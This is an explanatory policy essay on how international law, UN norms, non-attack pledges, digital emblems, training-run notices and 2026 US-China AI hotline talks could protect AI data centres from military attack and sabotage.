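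In 2024 the International Criminal Court set a precedent for prosecution when it issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over attacks on Ukraine's electricity network. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive, even where a site might have been a military objective. A prosecutor could make the same case about an attack on a data centre that hospitals depend on.

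### When armies and hospitals share the servers

Each data centre's legal status depends on its use, so The Intercept (2026) was too sweeping when it suggested that server farms may now have the same status as arms factories. But if an army uses part of a data centre for operations, the whole building can become a military objective.

The attacker must then assess proportionality, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for comparing the two, and states disagree about which damage counts as civilian harm. Suppose one of a data centre's ten halls runs targeting software and the other nine serve civilians. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel hold that the building is a single target, so damage to the nine civilian halls doesn't count. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must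 count that damage and look for a way to hit only the military hall.

Both views count foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example among patients whose hospital loses its records, but not inconvenience. People in Dubai who couldn't open their banking apps would not count unless they went hungry as a result. An attacker may have little idea what effects an attack will have, because cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building.

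*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says that backups elsewhere do not affect whether destroying a data centre offers a military advantage. Just Security agrees that a backed-up data centre can remain a target, but argues that the advantage would be smaller, so the attack could justify less civilian harm. A company that copies an army's data to several sites may therefore give its civilian customers at each site some extra legal protection.

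These rules tend to favour hacking over bombing. An attacker who accepts the ICRC's view would have to consider hacking first if it could disable only the military servers. Moffet and Travers similarly write, citing the *Tallinn Manual*, that an attacker should not disrupt a mainly civilian data centre when a more focused cyber operation would be enough.

The rules on proportionality may not cover some hacking, because they apply only to "attacks". Israel holds that a cyber operation is an attack only if the attacker expects it to cause death, injury or physical damage, while the ICRC would also count disabling a system. Most Tallinn Manual experts thought that data was not an "object", so corrupting a civilian training run during a war might not break any of the rules on targeting.

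A state can reduce the danger by keeping military and civilian computing apart, which the law requires where feasible. Just Security notes that North Korea's 2017 attack on South Korea's separate defence data centre did not affect civilian services. Moffet and Travers compare housing both kinds of computing in one data centre to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. The digital rights group SMEX thinks data centres should not be lawful targets at all, but it also wants governments, operators and the companies that lease space to take precautions to keep the centres from becoming targets.

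Companies have their own reasons to separate military from civilian computing. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that serving an army can expose them to attack and to legal claims. But an attack on a purely military cluster is easier to justify, and some armies also want to use commercial clouds because those have the best chips.

UNIDIR points out that an army's computing may run in data centres in a neutral state, which would give the enemy a reason to strike there and could widen the war. It also asks whether technicians who keep a shared data centre running could lose their protection as civilians.

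### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online in peacetime. The most relevant one is that a state should not use cyber means to intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure, or to impair its services to the public, in breach of its obligations under international law. Later that year, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms, and all UN members endorsed them again in 2021. In 2026, a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, took over from the temporary groups that had handled the subject. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, hopes the forum will take up the protection of shared data centres, but the forum works by consensus, so a single government can block a new norm.

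Each state decides which infrastructure is critical. Australia includes data storage and processing, and Britain includes data centres, but the United States does not. The Australian and British lists cover data centres in general and don't single out AI clusters. The wording of the norm also protects inference better than training, because a cluster that runs models for hospitals already serves the public, while one that is training a future model doesn't yet serve anyone.

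States have a poor record of following the norm. In December 2015, a few months after the experts reported, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Chinese hackers have also spent years inside American power and water networks. But the norm gives other states an agreed standard for condemning such acts, and the United States could easily strengthen its position by adding data centres to its list.

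### A pledge like India and Pakistan's

The UN norm doesn't name AI, so some people would like the main rivals to make a more specific promise. One model is the 1988 agreement in which India and Pakistan promised not to destroy or damage each other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else do so. The agreement is only a few pages long and involves no inspections. Every January since 1992, the two countries have exchanged lists of the sites covered, with their coordinates, and they continued to do so through the Kargil war of 1999 and after their fighting in May 2025.

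The United States and China could similarly list their largest AI data centres and promise not to attack them by any means. Mazarr's proposed pledge not to preempt each other's AI progress would serve as the general promise, and the lists would specify which sites it covered. Publishing the locations would reveal little, because satellites can already find the biggest sites. The promise would have to cover interference as well as damage, or it would not prohibit spoiling a training run.

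India and Pakistan have an additional reason to keep their promise, because radiation from a damaged reactor could drift back across the border. A state that ruins a rival's training run faces no comparable danger, and it may be able to act in secret. The 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping is a less encouraging precedent for limiting secret operations. They agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

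A pledge would do most to prevent strikes and open outages, because other countries could see them. It might still discourage some secret sabotage, since a government that got caught would have broken an explicit promise rather than a disputed rule about sovereignty.

Another difficulty, according to an article in Stratheia, is that nobody can verify whether a commercial data centre is doing military work at a particular moment. If listed sites could run targeting software, each side would have a reason to put it there, and the other would have a reason to abandon the pledge in a war. The simplest answer is to limit the pledge to peacetime and leave wartime attacks to existing law. A peacetime pledge would still cover the preventive sabotage that MAIM predicts.

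### Marking civilian services

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a digital version of the red cross that marks an ambulance as protected from attack. Medical and humanitarian organisations could attach this tamper-proof label to their servers and data, and hackers' software could check for it before doing any damage. In a shared data centre, the label would help an attacker who wanted to stop an AI training run without shutting down a hospital.

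The label might also tell criminals and ruthless states where the most vulnerable systems are. Supporters reply that attackers can usually find hospitals anyway, and that anyone who hit a labelled system could no longer call it an accident. More seriously, a label can't protect a server from losing its power or cooling. It also wouldn't cover banks, payments or most other civilian services unless states agreed to extend it far beyond its traditional purpose. Labelling is worthwhile for hospitals but would do little to protect an AI cluster.

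### Notice of large training runs

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. AI companies could similarly tell their governments before starting a very large training run, and the governments could tell rival states its approximate size and dates. A rival that saw a huge cluster start up would then be less likely to mistake it for something more threatening.

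But a saboteur would also learn from the notice when to act, and a training run is vulnerable for months, whereas a missile is in the air for only half an hour. Governments could reduce this risk by leaving out the location or by giving notice only after the run had finished, though a late notice would not calm a rival during the run.

A state could also leave its most secret training runs out of its notices. Radar can detect an unannounced missile launch, but nobody can reliably detect an unannounced training run from outside. Notice would work best alongside the kind of chip monitoring that MIRI proposes, because without monitoring it would mostly reassure a rival about the projects that worried it least.

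### Hotlines and the US-China talks

Of these ideas, a hotline has come closest to being adopted. Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

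The US and China held their first AI dialogue that month, though Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi's visit to Washington, both sides announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in or by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

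The published terms of the US-China talks are very short, and the two governments' versions use different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, which could cause confusion if the two governments ever tried to agree on a red line at superintelligence in the usual sense.

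玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese state-media commentary account, reported in October that the negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November. It called on them to settle what counts as a serious risk, which incidents each side must report and how soon, and what happens if one side doesn't. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

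A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 2016, however, the Obama administration used a link originally built for nuclear warnings to deliver a complaint to Moscow about Russian hacking during the presidential election. A hotline costs almost nothing, and it would be most valuable in the first days after a cluster failed, before investigators knew whether anyone had attacked it.

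Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with disputes over AI chips unresolved, and expected to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of AI talks as scheduled for November. In it, Gilad Abiri wanted the two governments to move on to discussing what developers must do before they release a system.

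The US-China AI terms announced in September cover exchanging views and reporting incidents, but include no promise not to interfere with each other's clusters. Bessent has described the incident reports as warnings about a country's own models. An American official could presumably use the same channel to ask whether China had sabotaged a training run, but the terms don't oblige China to reply.
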